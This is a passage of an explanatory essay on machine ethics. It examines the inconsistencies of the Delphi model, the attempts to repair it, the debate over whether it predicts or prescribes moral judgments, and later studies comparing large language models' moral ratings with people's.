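| Eight other cases of sacrificing one person for the rest | Wrong | All wrong |
| Five harmless but disgusting acts, such as a family eating its dead dog | Not wrong | All wrong |

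Delphi's answers to the two streetcar cases are philosophically inconsistent, but they predict people's judgments quite well, since people also find the push less acceptable than the switch. It did worse with 16 stories about behavior that is merely odd, such as putting ketchup all over a Caesar salad. A group of 330 people had rated the wrongness of these stories at an average of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 4. Delphi called 11 of them wrong and none a matter of choice. Its training material may partly explain this, because Jiang and colleagues deliberately mixed moral judgments with judgments about manners.

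Delphi's answers to individual questionnaire items were also inconsistent. Its answers disagreed with both the statement that an action "can never be wrong" if it conforms to society's traditions and the statement that such an action "may be wrong", although one of the two must be true. Of two statements meant to measure the same respect for religion, the one about religious tradition scored 3.5 out of 10 and the one about accordance with the scriptures scored 10.

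Fraser and colleagues call the result a "surprisingly consistent ethical framework", with exceptions, which seems generous. Averaging hundreds of prompts brings out a tendency in the training data, but it doesn't show that Delphi applies a principle when it judges a particular case. The stories suggest that it often doesn't. So do its answers in the human-rights probe, where it agreed with every general statement that people's welfare counts equally but failed to affirm some rights when the sentence named poor or homeless people.

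Fraser and colleagues add that inconsistency is easier to forgive in a person than in a program, because a program used by many people works like a policy. Newer models show some of the same sensitivity to wording.

### Delphi+

Jiang and colleagues tried two ways to fix the model. First, they retrained it on 78,131 questions that the public had put to the demo, about 2 percent of the total. They used keywords to find questions about gender and race. Around 13,000 were about gender, 16,000 about race and 30,000 about other identities such as religion and nationality. The rest were more general and included trade-offs like "mass genocide for greater good".

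At least three annotators reviewed Delphi's answer to each query and corrected the answer if they thought it was wrong. This produced about 200,000 new examples, which the researchers added to the original 1.7 million to train a model called Delphi+. Annotators who see an answer before judging it may be inclined to accept it, so they probably caught obvious errors better than subtle ones.

On the human-rights probe, Delphi+ failed on 0.68 percent of the statements (about 55), compared with 1.30 percent (about 105) for Delphi. The rate for socioeconomic groups fell from 6.07 to 2.02 percent. For religion it doubled from 0.22 to 0.44 percent, but this could be a change from one failed statement to two. When the statements included "should", the overall rate fell from 0.2 to 0.1 percent. By July 2022 Delphi+ was running on the public site.

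Halving the failures with a modest amount of new data is a real improvement, but the method can only repair kinds of mistakes that somebody has already found and the researchers have chosen to correct. Jiang and colleagues describe choosing what to correct as a first step toward Rawls's idea of using principles of justice to correct common opinion. Crowdworkers still supplied the verdicts, while the researchers decided which gaps needed filling.

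### Adding written rules

The second repair leaves Delphi unchanged and combines it with other programs and some explicit moral rules. The rules come from the philosopher Bernard Gert, who tried to set down the moral system that thoughtful people use in everyday life. They cover acts such as killing, causing pain, disabling and deceiving. Jiang and colleagues say they chose Gert's list to show that the approach works and do not endorse it over others.

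The hybrid system judges an event in four steps:

1. GPT-3 paraphrases the event, and another program splits it into its parts.
2. Delphi judges the original wording, the paraphrases and the parts separately. Meanwhile a model called COMET lists likely causes and effects of the event, and the written rules turn morally loaded terms in that list into further verdicts.
3. The system links any two verdicts that contradict each other.
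4. It searches for the best set of verdicts to keep and takes a majority vote among them.

The search in step 4 looks for the highest-scoring set of verdicts to keep. Each kept verdict adds points equal to its weight, which is 3 for Delphi's verdicts on the original event and its paraphrases, and 1 for all others. Each contradictory pair adds one more point unless the search keeps both verdicts. Dropping a verdict therefore raises the score when the number of kept verdicts it contradicts is greater than its weight.

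These are the verdicts for "mass genocide for greater good":

| What the verdict is about | Source | Verdict | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original wording | Delphi | Neutral | 3 |
| "Mass genocide in order to achieve a greater good" | Delphi | Negative | 3 |
| "Mass genocide in the name of the greater good" | Delphi | Negative | 3 |
| "Mass genocide" | Delphi | Negative | 1 |
| "Achieve a greater good" | Delphi | Positive | 1 |
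| Overall moral tone, killing and impartiality, each checked in two ways | Written rules | Six negatives | 1 each |

Suppose, for simplicity, that any two different verdicts contradict each other. The neutral verdict then contradicts ten others and the positive verdict contradicts nine more, making 19 contradictory pairs. If the system keeps only the nine negative verdicts, it gets 13 points for their weights and 19 for avoiding the contradictions, for a total of 32. Putting the neutral verdict back would add 3 points and lose 9, for a total of 26. Putting the positive verdict back instead would add 1 and lose 9, for a total of 24. The system therefore keeps only the nine negative verdicts.

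Three of Delphi's own five verdicts were negative, so a simple vote among them would have given the same answer without the written rules. Delphi called genocide for a greater good neutral in one wording and bad in two others that mean the same thing, so the hybrid benefits from asking more than once. The rules add protection when most of Delphi's answers are wrong. They also let a person see which verdicts the system kept and change a rule that seems mistaken.

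Jiang and colleagues found that the hybrid was 3.7 percentage points more accurate than Delphi on morally charged queries from the demo that had been difficult for Delphi, but 2.0 points less accurate on ordinary examples from the Norm Bank. If those differences held in general use, the hybrid would give more correct answers than Delphi only when more than about 35 percent of the questions were of the difficult kind. Someone might still prefer the hybrid at a much lower share, because errors on grave subjects such as genocide are worse than errors on everyday ones such as pajamas.

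## The dispute over whether Delphi predicts moral opinion or gives moral verdicts

Most public criticism of Delphi was about particular bad answers, which better training might have fixed. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2021), published within about a month of Delphi's release, objected to the task itself. *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022) extended the objection to every model that learns to give moral verdicts from people's verdicts. Both papers describe such models as "unsafe at any accuracy". In the 2022 revision of their preprint, Jiang and colleagues answered several of these arguments.

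### The most a model can learn from a population

The first argument is about what training can achieve. Training penalizes a model for giving a low probability to the annotator's answer. Talat and colleagues assume that Delphi's makers used the usual penalty, the negative logarithm of that probability.

Suppose 70 percent of annotators would call an act rude and 30 percent would call it fine. A model that gives "rude" a probability of 99 percent has an average penalty of 1.39, because the penalty is very large whenever an annotator says "fine". The average penalty is 0.69 at 50 percent and reaches its minimum of 0.61 at 70 percent. So the best possible model would reproduce the split that a poll of the same people would find. Talat and colleagues conclude that people should expect such a model only to mimic one population at one time.

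In 2022, Jiang and colleagues acknowledged that Delphi mainly reflects the moral expectations of the 21st-century United States, and in the journal version of the paper they narrowed this to a subset of the US population. They see predicting those people's judgments as the model's purpose.

Talat and colleagues also doubt that the Norm Bank is a good poll. Nobody knows what a representative sample of all moral situations would look like, and a short description leaves out context that can change people's judgments. They cite an experiment in which people chose differently in a moral dilemma when they acted it out in virtual reality than when they read about it.

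Many of Delphi's judgments aren't clearly moral. It answered "It's bad" to drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, and "you shouldn't" to drinking coffee, both for Mormons and for pregnant women. In the journal paper, Jiang and colleagues defend a broad collection of judgments by citing psychologists who find no coherent line between moral rules and social conventions. That defense covers wearing a miniskirt to a funeral, but drinking soy milk with an allergy breaks no convention and harms only the drinker. Readers therefore have to guess whether "It's bad" means immoral, rude or unhealthy.

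### The comparison with opinion surveys

Talat and colleagues also argue that Delphi's output is prescriptive, whatever its makers intend. Calling an action wrong means saying that people ought not to do it, so a system that outputs "It's wrong" creates and reinforces norms. In their view, a purely descriptive tool would need to be checked in the usual ways, such as by comparing its output with surveys and behavioral experiments.

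Jiang and colleagues reply that one can report moral opinions without endorsing them. The World Values Survey has asked thousands of people for their moral views since 1981 and publishes the most common answers by country. The social scientists who run it would deny promoting those answers. Jiang and colleagues want people to read Delphi's outputs in the same way.

This is a good answer to the strongest form of the claim, that giving a moral judgment is prescriptive "regardless of context". A game-show contestant guessing the most popular answer to a survey question can say "It's wrong" without condemning anything. But the contestant's answer is a prediction because of the context, and Delphi's website at first supplied very little context of that kind. The model was named after an oracle, and each answer began with "Delphi says".

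The comparison with a survey also fails because Delphi gives readers less information. A survey reports who answered, when, and how they divided. If 55 percent of people accept a white lie and 45 percent don't, the survey shows both numbers. Delphi would show "It's okay", just as it would if the split were 95 to 5. The later disclaimer about US crowdworkers explained where the answers came from, but not how many people would have disagreed.

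Delphi's answer on capital punishment, for example, was "It's discretionary", according to Nautilus. A poll would show large groups for and against, but few people in either group think executions are a matter of personal choice, so the answer is inaccurate as a report of opinion.

The survey comparison therefore supports a different interface from the one the public used. Delphi already computes probabilities for its possible answers, so a website could show "about 55 percent of our annotators would accept this". Jiang and colleagues list outputs of this kind as future work. Someone would first have to check the percentages against real polls, as Talat and colleagues ask, because a model can be unsure for reasons other than disagreement among people. Delphi gave different verdicts on practicing the drums at 12:15 and at 12:30, although public opinion is unlikely to differ between those times.

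Delphi's makers also sometimes wrote as if it did more than predict. They called the Norm Bank a "moral textbook" for machines, and AI2's newsletter described Delphi as "capable of suggesting moral judgments about any situation". Talat and colleagues point out that in the first version of the Delphi paper, three authors marked some outputs as "approximately correct". The label could mean correct as a prediction, but the authors' own opinion is a poor way to check a prediction about other people.

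Even reporting opinions can change them. Jiang and colleagues cite research showing that people are more likely to say an action should be avoided if they believe most others avoid it. Published surveys can have this effect too, so the objection isn't specific to Delphi. However, people in the minority can also see from a survey that others share their view.

### Refusing the role of moral authority

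Jiang and colleagues say that Delphi should not serve as a moral authority or a source of ethical advice. They recognize that people often read intentions into a machine's sentences, and they support regulation to prevent misuse. In the journal version, they write that Delphi "certainly is not ready" to be an authoritative guide and leave it to theorists and society to debate whether a successor might give advice. This position is slightly weaker, because "not ready" suggests that the obstacle may be Delphi's quality.

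These statements address people who might follow Delphi's verdicts, but Jiang and colleagues also used the verdicts to control other programs. In one experiment, a language model proposed several ways to continue a short story and Delphi picked the most morally positive. In a story about a boy who joins a handball game, the version guided by Delphi ended with his parents being proud of him, while a version chosen for cheerful wording ended with him happy to have made the other children jealous. Human raters judged the stories guided by Delphi to be kinder and more considerate overall.

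When the program acts on "It's good", it treats Delphi's output as an instruction, not as a forecast of what annotators would say, so Talat and colleagues are right about this use. But the decision to treat the prediction as an instruction belongs to the people who connected the two programs. Jiang and colleagues accept this when they write that humans, not algorithms, should decide when and how to apply Delphi's moral sense in automated decisions.

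### Whether conflicting judgments can become one verdict

Jiang and colleagues presented the diversity of their crowdworkers' judgments as a strength. Talat and colleagues object that diverse judgments conflict. A description of opinion can include both sides of a conflict, but a system that prescribes has to choose between them, and they think conflicting moral judgments are "incommensurable", meaning there is no common scale for weighing them. They argue that wanting diversity in a prescriptive system means wanting it to contradict itself.

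Jiang and colleagues call this "philosophically mistaken". They say a moral theory can start from inconsistent judgments, though the finished theory has to be consistent. Scientists often begin with conflicting measurements and resolve the conflicts with better samples or a better theory. Some moral philosophers work similarly, while others search conflicting intuitions for the most basic principles that fit together.

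The reply is right about where moral inquiry starts, but it depends on something later resolving the conflicts. A scientist with two conflicting measurements looks for the faulty instrument, whereas Delphi's training only makes the more common answer more likely. Counting answers can also create contradictions that no individual's answers contained.

| | Is it a lie? | Is every lie wrong? | Is it wrong to say it? |
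|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cara | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each person is consistent. Ben thinks some lies are harmless, and Cara thinks that praising a cake is a polite formula and not a lie. But the majority holds that praising the cake is a lie, that every lie is wrong, and that praising the cake isn't wrong. A model that predicted the majority perfectly on all three questions would contradict itself. To remove the contradiction, somebody has to decide which answer to give up, and the votes don't determine which. Jiang and colleagues concede that Delphi doesn't resolve inconsistencies in the way these philosophical methods require.

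### The marbles in the jar

Talat and colleagues reject one reason for trusting the majority on moral questions, which is that it tends to be right. They contrast morality with the weight of an ox, which anyone can check. At a contest that Francis Galton described in 1907, people guessed an ox's weight, and their average guess came very close. Talat and colleagues call it a "category error" to treat morality as the same kind of thing.

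Jiang and colleagues use a similar example to suggest the opposite. One person's guess at the number of marbles in a jar may be far off, but the average of many guesses is usually closer. If there are objective moral truths, combining many people's judgments might approach them in the same way. They raise this possibility without taking a position on it.

Averaging works for marbles because some people guess too high and others too low, so their errors tend to cancel. For yes-or-no questions, the equivalent is a majority vote. The table shows how often the majority is right when judges decide independently.

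| Number of judges | Each is right 60% of the time | Each is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

With 101 judges who are each right 60 percent of the time, the expected number of correct votes is about 61. The actual number is usually within five of that, so it rarely drops below the 51 needed for a majority. If a shared prejudice makes each judge right only 40 percent of the time, the expected number is about 40, and the actual number rarely reaches 51. The majority is then wrong almost every time, so a single judge, who is still right 40 percent of the time, would be a much better guide.

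If people are right 60 percent of the time on average across all questions, the majority's verdicts may be only slightly more accurate. Suppose each judge is right 70 percent of the time on two-thirds of the questions but only 40 percent of the time on the rest, where the judges share a prejudice. The average is still 60 percent. The majority of 101 judges will be right on nearly all the questions in the first group and wrong on nearly all those in the second, so it will be right about 67 percent of the time overall. Adding more judges won't raise this, because they would share the same prejudice.

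Talat and colleagues give examples of widely shared moral errors. Many people once accepted slavery, and in parts of Europe most people still hold prejudiced views about the Roma. These examples fit the argument about shared bias better than the claim of a category error. If moral questions had no right answers, the majority couldn't be wrong about the Roma, but Talat and colleagues think it is. Their two points are compatible only if moral questions can have right answers that no measurement could confirm.

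The main trouble with the marble comparison is that counting the marbles shows whether the crowd guessed well, but there is no such check for a disputed moral question. Nobody can tell from the votes alone which column of the table applies. Agreement among people with very different backgrounds would be some evidence against a shared bias, and Jiang and colleagues cite research that finds important similarities between moral systems around the world. But Delphi's annotators had similar backgrounds, and most of its labels began as one worker's opinion rather than a vote.

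### Rawls's correction and how far Delphi follows it

Rawls's later view, that principles must also correct common opinion, offers a remedy for shared bias. He called the method reflective equilibrium.

Suppose someone thinks it is fine for a café to hire only young waiters, but also believes that jobs should go to whoever can do them best. These views conflict, so the person has to change one. They might decide that the café is wrong, or find a good reason to narrow the principle. They then test the revised view against other cases and keep adjusting until their principles and judgments fit together. Along the way, they may reject a widely held opinion because it conflicts with a principle, or revise a principle to keep a judgment they can't honestly give up.

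Jiang and colleagues say that Delphi "does not complete both ends" of this process, and they offer Delphi+ and the hybrid system as first steps toward it.

Delphi+ makes only limited progress, because its verdicts still came from crowdworkers. If the workers had shared a prejudice on one of the added topics, Delphi+ would have had no principle for correcting it.

The hybrid's written rules can override Delphi's answer to a particular question, but Delphi doesn't learn from this, and the rules stay fixed even when a case gives good reason to change them. Gert meant the rules to describe common opinion, so they can correct Delphi when it departs from that opinion, as it did on genocide, but they are less suited to showing that common opinion is mistaken.

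The human-rights test is closer to what Rawls had in mind, because it holds Delphi to a principle whether or not the annotators agree. Jiang and colleagues note that the Universal Declaration excludes the opinions of people who support slavery, and they accept this. They say their aims are mainly descriptive but allow for some counteracting of social bias.

That allowance conflicts with the survey comparison. If survey respondents are prejudiced against homeless people, removing that prejudice from the results makes the survey less accurate. Fixing Delphi's errors about homeless people likewise improved its description of its annotators' views only if the errors misrepresented those views. If the annotators did hold the prejudice, the fix made Delphi fairer but less accurate as a predictor. Jiang and colleagues had a good moral reason to want the fairer model, even if it predicted opinion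 less accurately.

### Who answers for a verdict

Talat and colleagues' last main argument is about accountability. A crowdworker who judges an action can, in principle, defend or retract that judgment. Delphi recombines many such judgments into new verdicts that no worker gave or can withdraw. Talat and colleagues describe the result as "not a voice of any particular person, organization, or company". If a developer built such a model into an automated system, the people it affected might have nobody to argue with, even where the law lets them challenge the decision.

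Jiang and colleagues answer the other arguments directly but don't reply separately to this one. They come closest by saying that humans should remain in charge, releasing their code and data for others to examine, and listing explanations of a model's judgments as an open problem.

Talat and colleagues overstate the difficulty of assigning responsibility in Delphi's own case. The Allen Institute built the model and ran the website, so critics knew whom to blame, and the institute changed the site in response. Responsibility would be harder to assign if a company used Delphi in a product, because the company could blame the researchers, who could cite their disclaimer.

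Talat and colleagues prefer safety measures that need no moral judgment from the machine, and they give the seat belt as an example. Such measures can handle many dangers, but they can't settle what a chatbot should say when a user asks whether to lie to a friend, and the chatbot has to respond somehow.

Their argument about debate is stronger. Someone who thinks another person's verdict is wrong can give them a reason, but a visitor to Delphi's website could only reword the question. Moral opinion has often changed because a minority kept arguing. If researchers in 1800 had trained and tested a model on the majority's views in a slaveholding society, the test would have counted an abolitionist's answers as errors.

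Jiang and colleagues agree that morality changes and say models like Delphi will need continual updating. But an update can reflect a change of opinion only after people have argued for it elsewhere. If many people came to rely on the model, its earlier verdicts could also influence the labels used to train the next version. This may already have happened on a small scale with Delphi+, whose annotators saw Delphi's answer before giving their own.

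## How closely general-purpose models match people's moral ratings

Delphi learned to predict people's moral judgments from about 1.7 million labeled examples. In *Can AI language models replace human participants?*, Dillion, Tandon and colleagues (2023) reported that GPT-3.5, a general-purpose OpenAI model, gave moral ratings that correlated at 0.95 with people's average ratings after seeing only 16 labeled examples.

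### The correlation of 0.95

Dillion and colleagues took their scenarios from five published psychology papers. The scenarios ranged from shouting at a waiter or taking another driver's parking space to pulling someone out of the path of a car. People had already rated them, so the researchers could use each scenario's average human rating, on a scale from -4 (very immoral) to 4 (very moral). They gave 16 scenarios to GPT-3.5 as examples and then had it rate the other 464.

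They also checked that GPT-3.5 hadn't simply memorized the scenarios. In the one dataset where they could separate the raters by gender and age, the correlation was above 0.93 for every group. GPT-3.5 also did better than Delphi.

Dillion and colleagues called the result "just one anecdote" and suggested that moral ratings might be unusually easy to predict because they depend heavily on whether someone acted on purpose, caused damage and had a vulnerable victim, all of which a sentence usually makes clear. GPT-3.5 did worse when considerations conflicted. People condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but GPT-3.5 didn't. It also judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did.

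Axios' *Social scientists look to AI models to study human behavior* (2023) reported that GPT-3.5's responses "correlated 95%" with human ones. A correlation of 0.95 means that a straight-line formula based on GPT-3.5's ratings would account for about 90 percent (0.95 squared) of the variation in the human averages, not that the model and people agreed 95 percent of the time. Much of the variation is the difference between very bad acts and very good ones.

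### What a high correlation can hide

Suppose people and a model rate ten actions as follows.

| Actions | People's average rating | Model's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Four terrible acts | -4 each | -4 each |
| Four admirable acts | 4 each | 4 each |
| First disputed act | 1 | -1 |
| Second disputed act | -1 | 1 |

The model's ratings of the two disputed acts have the opposite sign from people's. Because each set of ratings averages zero, the correlation is the sum of the products of the paired ratings, divided by the square root of the product of the two sums of squares. The eight easy acts add 8 × 16 = 128 to the sum of products and the two disputed acts subtract 2, leaving 126. Each sum of squares is 128 + 2 = 130. The correlation is therefore 126/130, or about 0.97, although it would be -1 for the two disputed acts alone.

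Real test items can be just as lopsided. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) collected new ratings from people for 30 of the scenarios from the 2023 study, and published the average for each one in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*. Every average was either below -1.9 or above 2.3. A program that could output only "good" or "bad", and sorted all 30 correctly, would have a correlation of 0.99 with those averages. The four language models in the study had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99. These correlations show that the models could tell good acts from bad ones, but hardly test whether they knew which of two bad acts people consider worse. The full set of 464 scenarios included milder wrongs, so it was probably a somewhat harder test.

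Averaging people's ratings also raises the model's correlation with them. Individual raters differed from the average by about 1.6 points on a typical scenario. By a rough calculation from the published figures, one person's ratings of these 30 scenarios would correlate at about 0.87 with the average. A model at 0.95 or above therefore matches the average more closely than a typical person does. This is useful to a researcher who wants to know the average opinion, but it's possible that no one holds that opinion.

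### Ratings that rise together but differ in size

In a 2025 study, Grizzard and colleagues tested whether models whose moral ratings correlate with people's also agree with them. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) summarizes the study. The researchers compared 940 people's ratings of 60 moral, immoral or neutral situations with predictions from GPT-4o and the version of GPT-3.5 that Dillion and colleagues had used. The correlations were high, but the models' ratings differed clearly from people's in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral actions as better than people did, and bad actions as worse.

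This kind of exaggeration doesn't lower a correlation. If people rate four actions at -2, -1, 1 and 2, and a model rates them at -4, -2, 2 and 4, the correlation is still 1.

One of the two models used nine different scores for the 60 situations and the other used 16, while the human averages took 57 different values. Averaging explains part of this difference, because the mean of hundreds of ratings can be almost any decimal. A single person rating the same situations would also reuse a few scores. But the repetition still matters when using these models to compare two actions, because they gave identical scores to situations that people rated very differently.

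In a newer study too, the model with the highest correlation did not have the smallest errors. *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (Dillion, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared four models' ratings of 144 scenarios with those of 727 Americans. OpenAI's GPT-5 had the highest correlation, 0.97, but its typical error was about 1 point on the scale from -4 to 4. Qwen-3-32B, a smaller Chinese model, had a typical error of about 0.75 points. For comparison, when the researchers split the human raters into two random halves, the halves' average ratings differed by only 0.23 points.

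Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, group Grizzard and colleagues' study with other skeptical papers and argue that the skeptical case in recent work of this sort is overstated. Their evidence is about whether models can identify the considerations that matter in a dilemma. A model could do that well and still give extreme ratings more often than people do, so the two results are compatible.

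### Changing a few words

Schröder and colleagues suspected that the models did well on the 2023 scenarios because similar sentences were common in their training data. To test this, they rewrote each of their 30 scenarios so that the words stayed almost the same but the meaning changed, in one case by altering a single letter. They had 400 Americans each rate either the originals or the rewritten versions, and kept the ratings of the 374 who passed an attention check. They also collected ratings from GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini (a small OpenAI model from 2024), Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, and CENTAUR, a version of Llama that other researchers had fine-tuned on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments.

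These are some of the average ratings, with the original version first in each pair.

| Original and rewritten scenario | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigning to release *wrongfully* / *rightfully* convicted prisoners | 2.60 / -1.35 | 3.86 / 3.81 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to *shame* / *shave* him | -2.94 / 0.48 | -3.90 / -3.82 |
| Finding an expensive briefcase and trying to locate its *owner* / *key* | 3.36 / -0.47 | 3.64 / 3.74 |
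| *Taking a shortcut* / *running* on a marathon course in order to win | -2.51 / 1.22 | -3.80 / -3.90 |
| Setting traps to kill *stray cats* / *rats* | -2.78 / 1.24 | -3.96 / -1.59 |

People's ratings changed by an average of 2.20 points between the two versions, compared with 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 1.18 for Llama and 1.25 for CENTAUR. On the rewritten scenarios, the models' correlation with people's ratings fell to 0.46 for GPT-3.5, 0.53 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.61 for CENTAUR and 0.64 for Llama. CENTAUR had been trained on millions of human responses, but this evidently had not helped it.

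Schröder and colleagues conclude that language models generalize to sentences with similar wording rather than similar meaning. Delphi often changed its verdict because of irrelevant details, and such details still affect newer models. The models in this study had the opposite problem, as their ratings barely changed when a word reversed the meaning of a sentence.

Dillion, who led the 2023 study, and a new group of colleagues (2026) blame the test items. Some of the rewritten scenarios barely make sense, such as rescuing "a tree from an injured kitten" or closing an elevator door before "an elderly mosquito" can get in. When people rated how confusing the scenarios were, the rewritten ones averaged 2.70, compared with 1.45 for the originals. People also disagreed more about how moral the rewritten ones were. If raters can't tell what a sentence means, their average rating is a poor target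 for a model to match.

The researchers then wrote new versions of 72 scenarios from the 2023 study, changing the meaning but keeping the sentences sensible. On these, the correlations were between 0.89 and 0.95 for GPT-5, Qwen-3-32B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5. GPT-4o-mini was in both studies, and its correlation was only 0.53 on the other group's sentences, so most of the difference must come from the sentences.

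On Schröder and colleagues' items, the models' errors were 1.08 points larger for the rewritten versions than for the originals, and confusion explains only part of that difference. Adjusting for how confusing people found each item reduced it to 0.63 points, which was still statistically significant. Also adjusting for how much people disagreed reduced it to 0.44, which was not. But with only 30 pairs, plausible values for that last figure ranged from -0.21 to 1.08, so the data are about as consistent with no remaining difference as with a large one. The second adjustment also removes some of what a critic would want to measure, because people may disagree about an item when it is morally difficult as well as when it is badly written. Dillion and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two.

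Some of the failures also involved clear sentences. For example, GPT-4o-mini rated freeing "rightfully convicted prisoners" almost as highly as freeing innocent ones. People may have skimmed some sentences too. They gave a clearly positive average rating of 1.76 to helping a man in a wheelchair "into a busy intersection", where the original sentence had him crossing it.

The new scenarios may also be easier because of how Dillion and colleagues created them. They varied the help or harm caused, the victim's vulnerability and whether the person acted intentionally, which are nearly the same features that the 2023 paper suggested a language model could easily detect. The high correlations show that models respond to those features in unfamiliar sentences. They are weaker evidence of how models judge cases like the prisoners, where the act sounds kind and a single adverb makes it wrong.

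### What happens as people disagree more

All these studies compare models with an average. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) compares them with how people's verdicts divide. The researchers collected posts from "Am I the Asshole?" published between July and December 2024, and readers' verdicts from the comments. Because models train on a lot of Reddit text, the researchers used GPT-4o-mini to retell each story in neutral language. They discarded every story that GPT-4o-mini still identified as coming from the forum, which left 7.2 percent. The final dataset has 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 human judgments, about 32 per dilemma. Each judgment consists of a verdict that the behavior was acceptable or unacceptable, and a reason.

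The researchers gave a model each dilemma as many times as there were human judgments of it, using a setting that lets the answer vary between attempts. They then measured the difference between the share of people who answered "acceptable" and the share of the model's answers that were "acceptable." If those shares are 60 percent and 90 percent, the gap is 30 points.

The average gap was about 25 points for the best models, from OpenAI, and 28 for Anthropic's Claude models. Combining the answers of all ten models reduced the gap to 22. The models matched people well when at least 90 percent of the commenters agreed. When the commenters were almost evenly divided, the gap was about 34 points for the OpenAI models and 30 for all ten models combined. In those cases, even the best models often gave the same verdict nearly every time, usually "acceptable".

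It helps to compare these figures with two very simple programs. One always gives the majority's verdict, and the other answers at random.

| Share of people who give the majority verdict | Gap if a program always gives that verdict | Gap if a program answers at random |
|---|---|---|
| 95 percent | 5 points | 45 points |
| 75 percent | 25 points | 25 points |
| 55 percent | 45 points | 5 points |

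If the dilemmas are spread evenly between complete agreement and an even split, as Russo and colleagues say they nearly were, both programs have an average gap of 25 points. The best single models did no better overall. The table also shows that some of the widening gap is built into the measure. Any model that commits to one verdict will score worse as people become more divided, even if it always picks the majority's verdict, and so would a person who answered the same question 32 times.

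So someone who asks one of these models about a quarrel and gets the same firm answer every time can't take that as a sign that other people would agree. The result doesn't show, however, that the models' verdicts on divisive questions were bad.

Russo and colleagues also found less variety in the models' reasons than in people's. They sorted the values mentioned in the explanations into 60 groups, such as honesty and child welfare. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6 percent of their mentions, compared with 35.2 percent for people's ten most common. Nine values were on both lists. Autonomy accounted for 22.3 percent of the models' mentions and 5.5 percent of people's. The difference in variety was largest for the dilemmas that divided people most.

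The researchers narrowed the gap by changing the prompt. For each topic, they worked out which values people usually mention, drew a different set of them at random for each attempt, and had the model reason from that set. They report that this improved the match with people by 64.3 percent. The variety came from the human explanations, so the result is not evidence that the models would have produced it unprompted.

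Another way to measure disagreement is to ask the model to estimate it. Dillion and colleagues (2026) compared questioning a model 500 times per scenario with asking it to estimate how people's ratings would be distributed. The direct estimates were generally closer to the real distributions. GPT-5's estimates of how widely people's ratings of each scenario would spread had a correlation of 0.53 with the actual spread, a moderate relationship that is strong enough to flag some divisive questions but misses others. These estimates are roughly what Delphi's website lacked, an indication of how many people would disagree.

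GPT-5's stated confidence in a rating was almost unrelated to how far the rating was from people's average (a correlation of -0.02). Across the four models, errors tended to be larger where people disagreed more, by about one point for each extra point in the spread of people's ratings, though this analysis also included Schröder and colleagues' confusing items.

The same researchers tested two older models on 36 questions about family life and gender roles from an international survey of 32 countries. The models' predictions correlated with the national averages at 0.60 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 0.50 for Llama 3.3 70B. Attitudes to family life vary less than attitudes to killing and rescuing, and a narrower range tends to lower a correlation. But people and countries do differ on questions like these, and both correlations are far below 0.95. GPT-4.1's predictions were among the most accurate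 for the United States and among the least accurate for Japan.

A model that can roughly predict a population's views can still be poor at predicting those of individual members. When the researchers gave Llama the age, sex, religion and other details of individual respondents, its predictions had a correlation of only 0.28 with their actual answers.

### Driverless cars and runaway trolleys

Dilemmas about who should die force a model to choose, so they show what it does when it can't give a middling rating. The Moral Machine was an online experiment in which people around the world decided whom a driverless car should spare when a fatal crash was unavoidable. In *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, Bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2025) gave 52 models randomly generated versions of these crashes. Most models judged 10,000 or 50,000 crashes each.

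The researchers calculated how much each characteristic, such as age or species, changed the chance that the model would spare someone, averaged over everything else that varied. A value of 0.6 for species means humans were spared 60 percentage points more often than pets. Zero means no preference, and a negative number means the opposite preference. These are approximate values for people and four models.

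| Preference | People | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro (latest version tested) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.6 | over 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | over 0.7 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 | 0.5 | over 0.5 | -0.4 | 0.7 |
| Women over men | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Fit people over unfit people | 0.2 | -0.1 | -0.1 | -0.5 | -0.3 |

All four models, like people, favored saving humans over pets, and most also favored saving the larger group. But they often did so more consistently than people. Russo and colleagues found the same loss of disagreement. If 80 percent of people would save the human and 20 percent the pet, the value for people is 0.6. A model that always saves the human matches the majority's opinion but gets a value of 1.

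The models' differences from each other are harder to explain this way. Claude 3 Opus favored the car's passengers and the GPT-4 models strongly favored pedestrians, while people as a whole had only a slight preference. Between two versions, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash went from strongly favoring passengers (-0.7) to favoring pedestrians just as strongly (0.7). The update from version 3 to 3.5 brought Anthropic's Claude Sonnet closer to people's judgments but moved Claude Haiku further away. Among the models with published weights, larger ones generally matched people more closely.

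Matching people's moral judgments more closely isn't always an improvement. People in the experiment preferred to save the fit over the unfit and those of high social status over those of low status. A model that ignored fitness and status would count as less human-like, but many would think it fairer. Claude 3 Opus instead favored unfit people and those of low status.

In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-mini, on the two streetcar cases that Fraser and colleagues had given to Delphi. The trolley problem involves pulling a lever, which kills one person to save five. In the footbridge dilemma, saving the five requires pushing someone off a bridge to their death. The researchers asked each model each question 1,000 times. OpenAI trained the series that o1-mini belongs to to work through a problem at length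 before answering. The table shows the percentage of each kind of response.

| Response | Lever: GPT-4o | Lever: o1-mini | Push: GPT-4o | Push: o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 41.5 | 99.2 | 0.0 | 40.1 |
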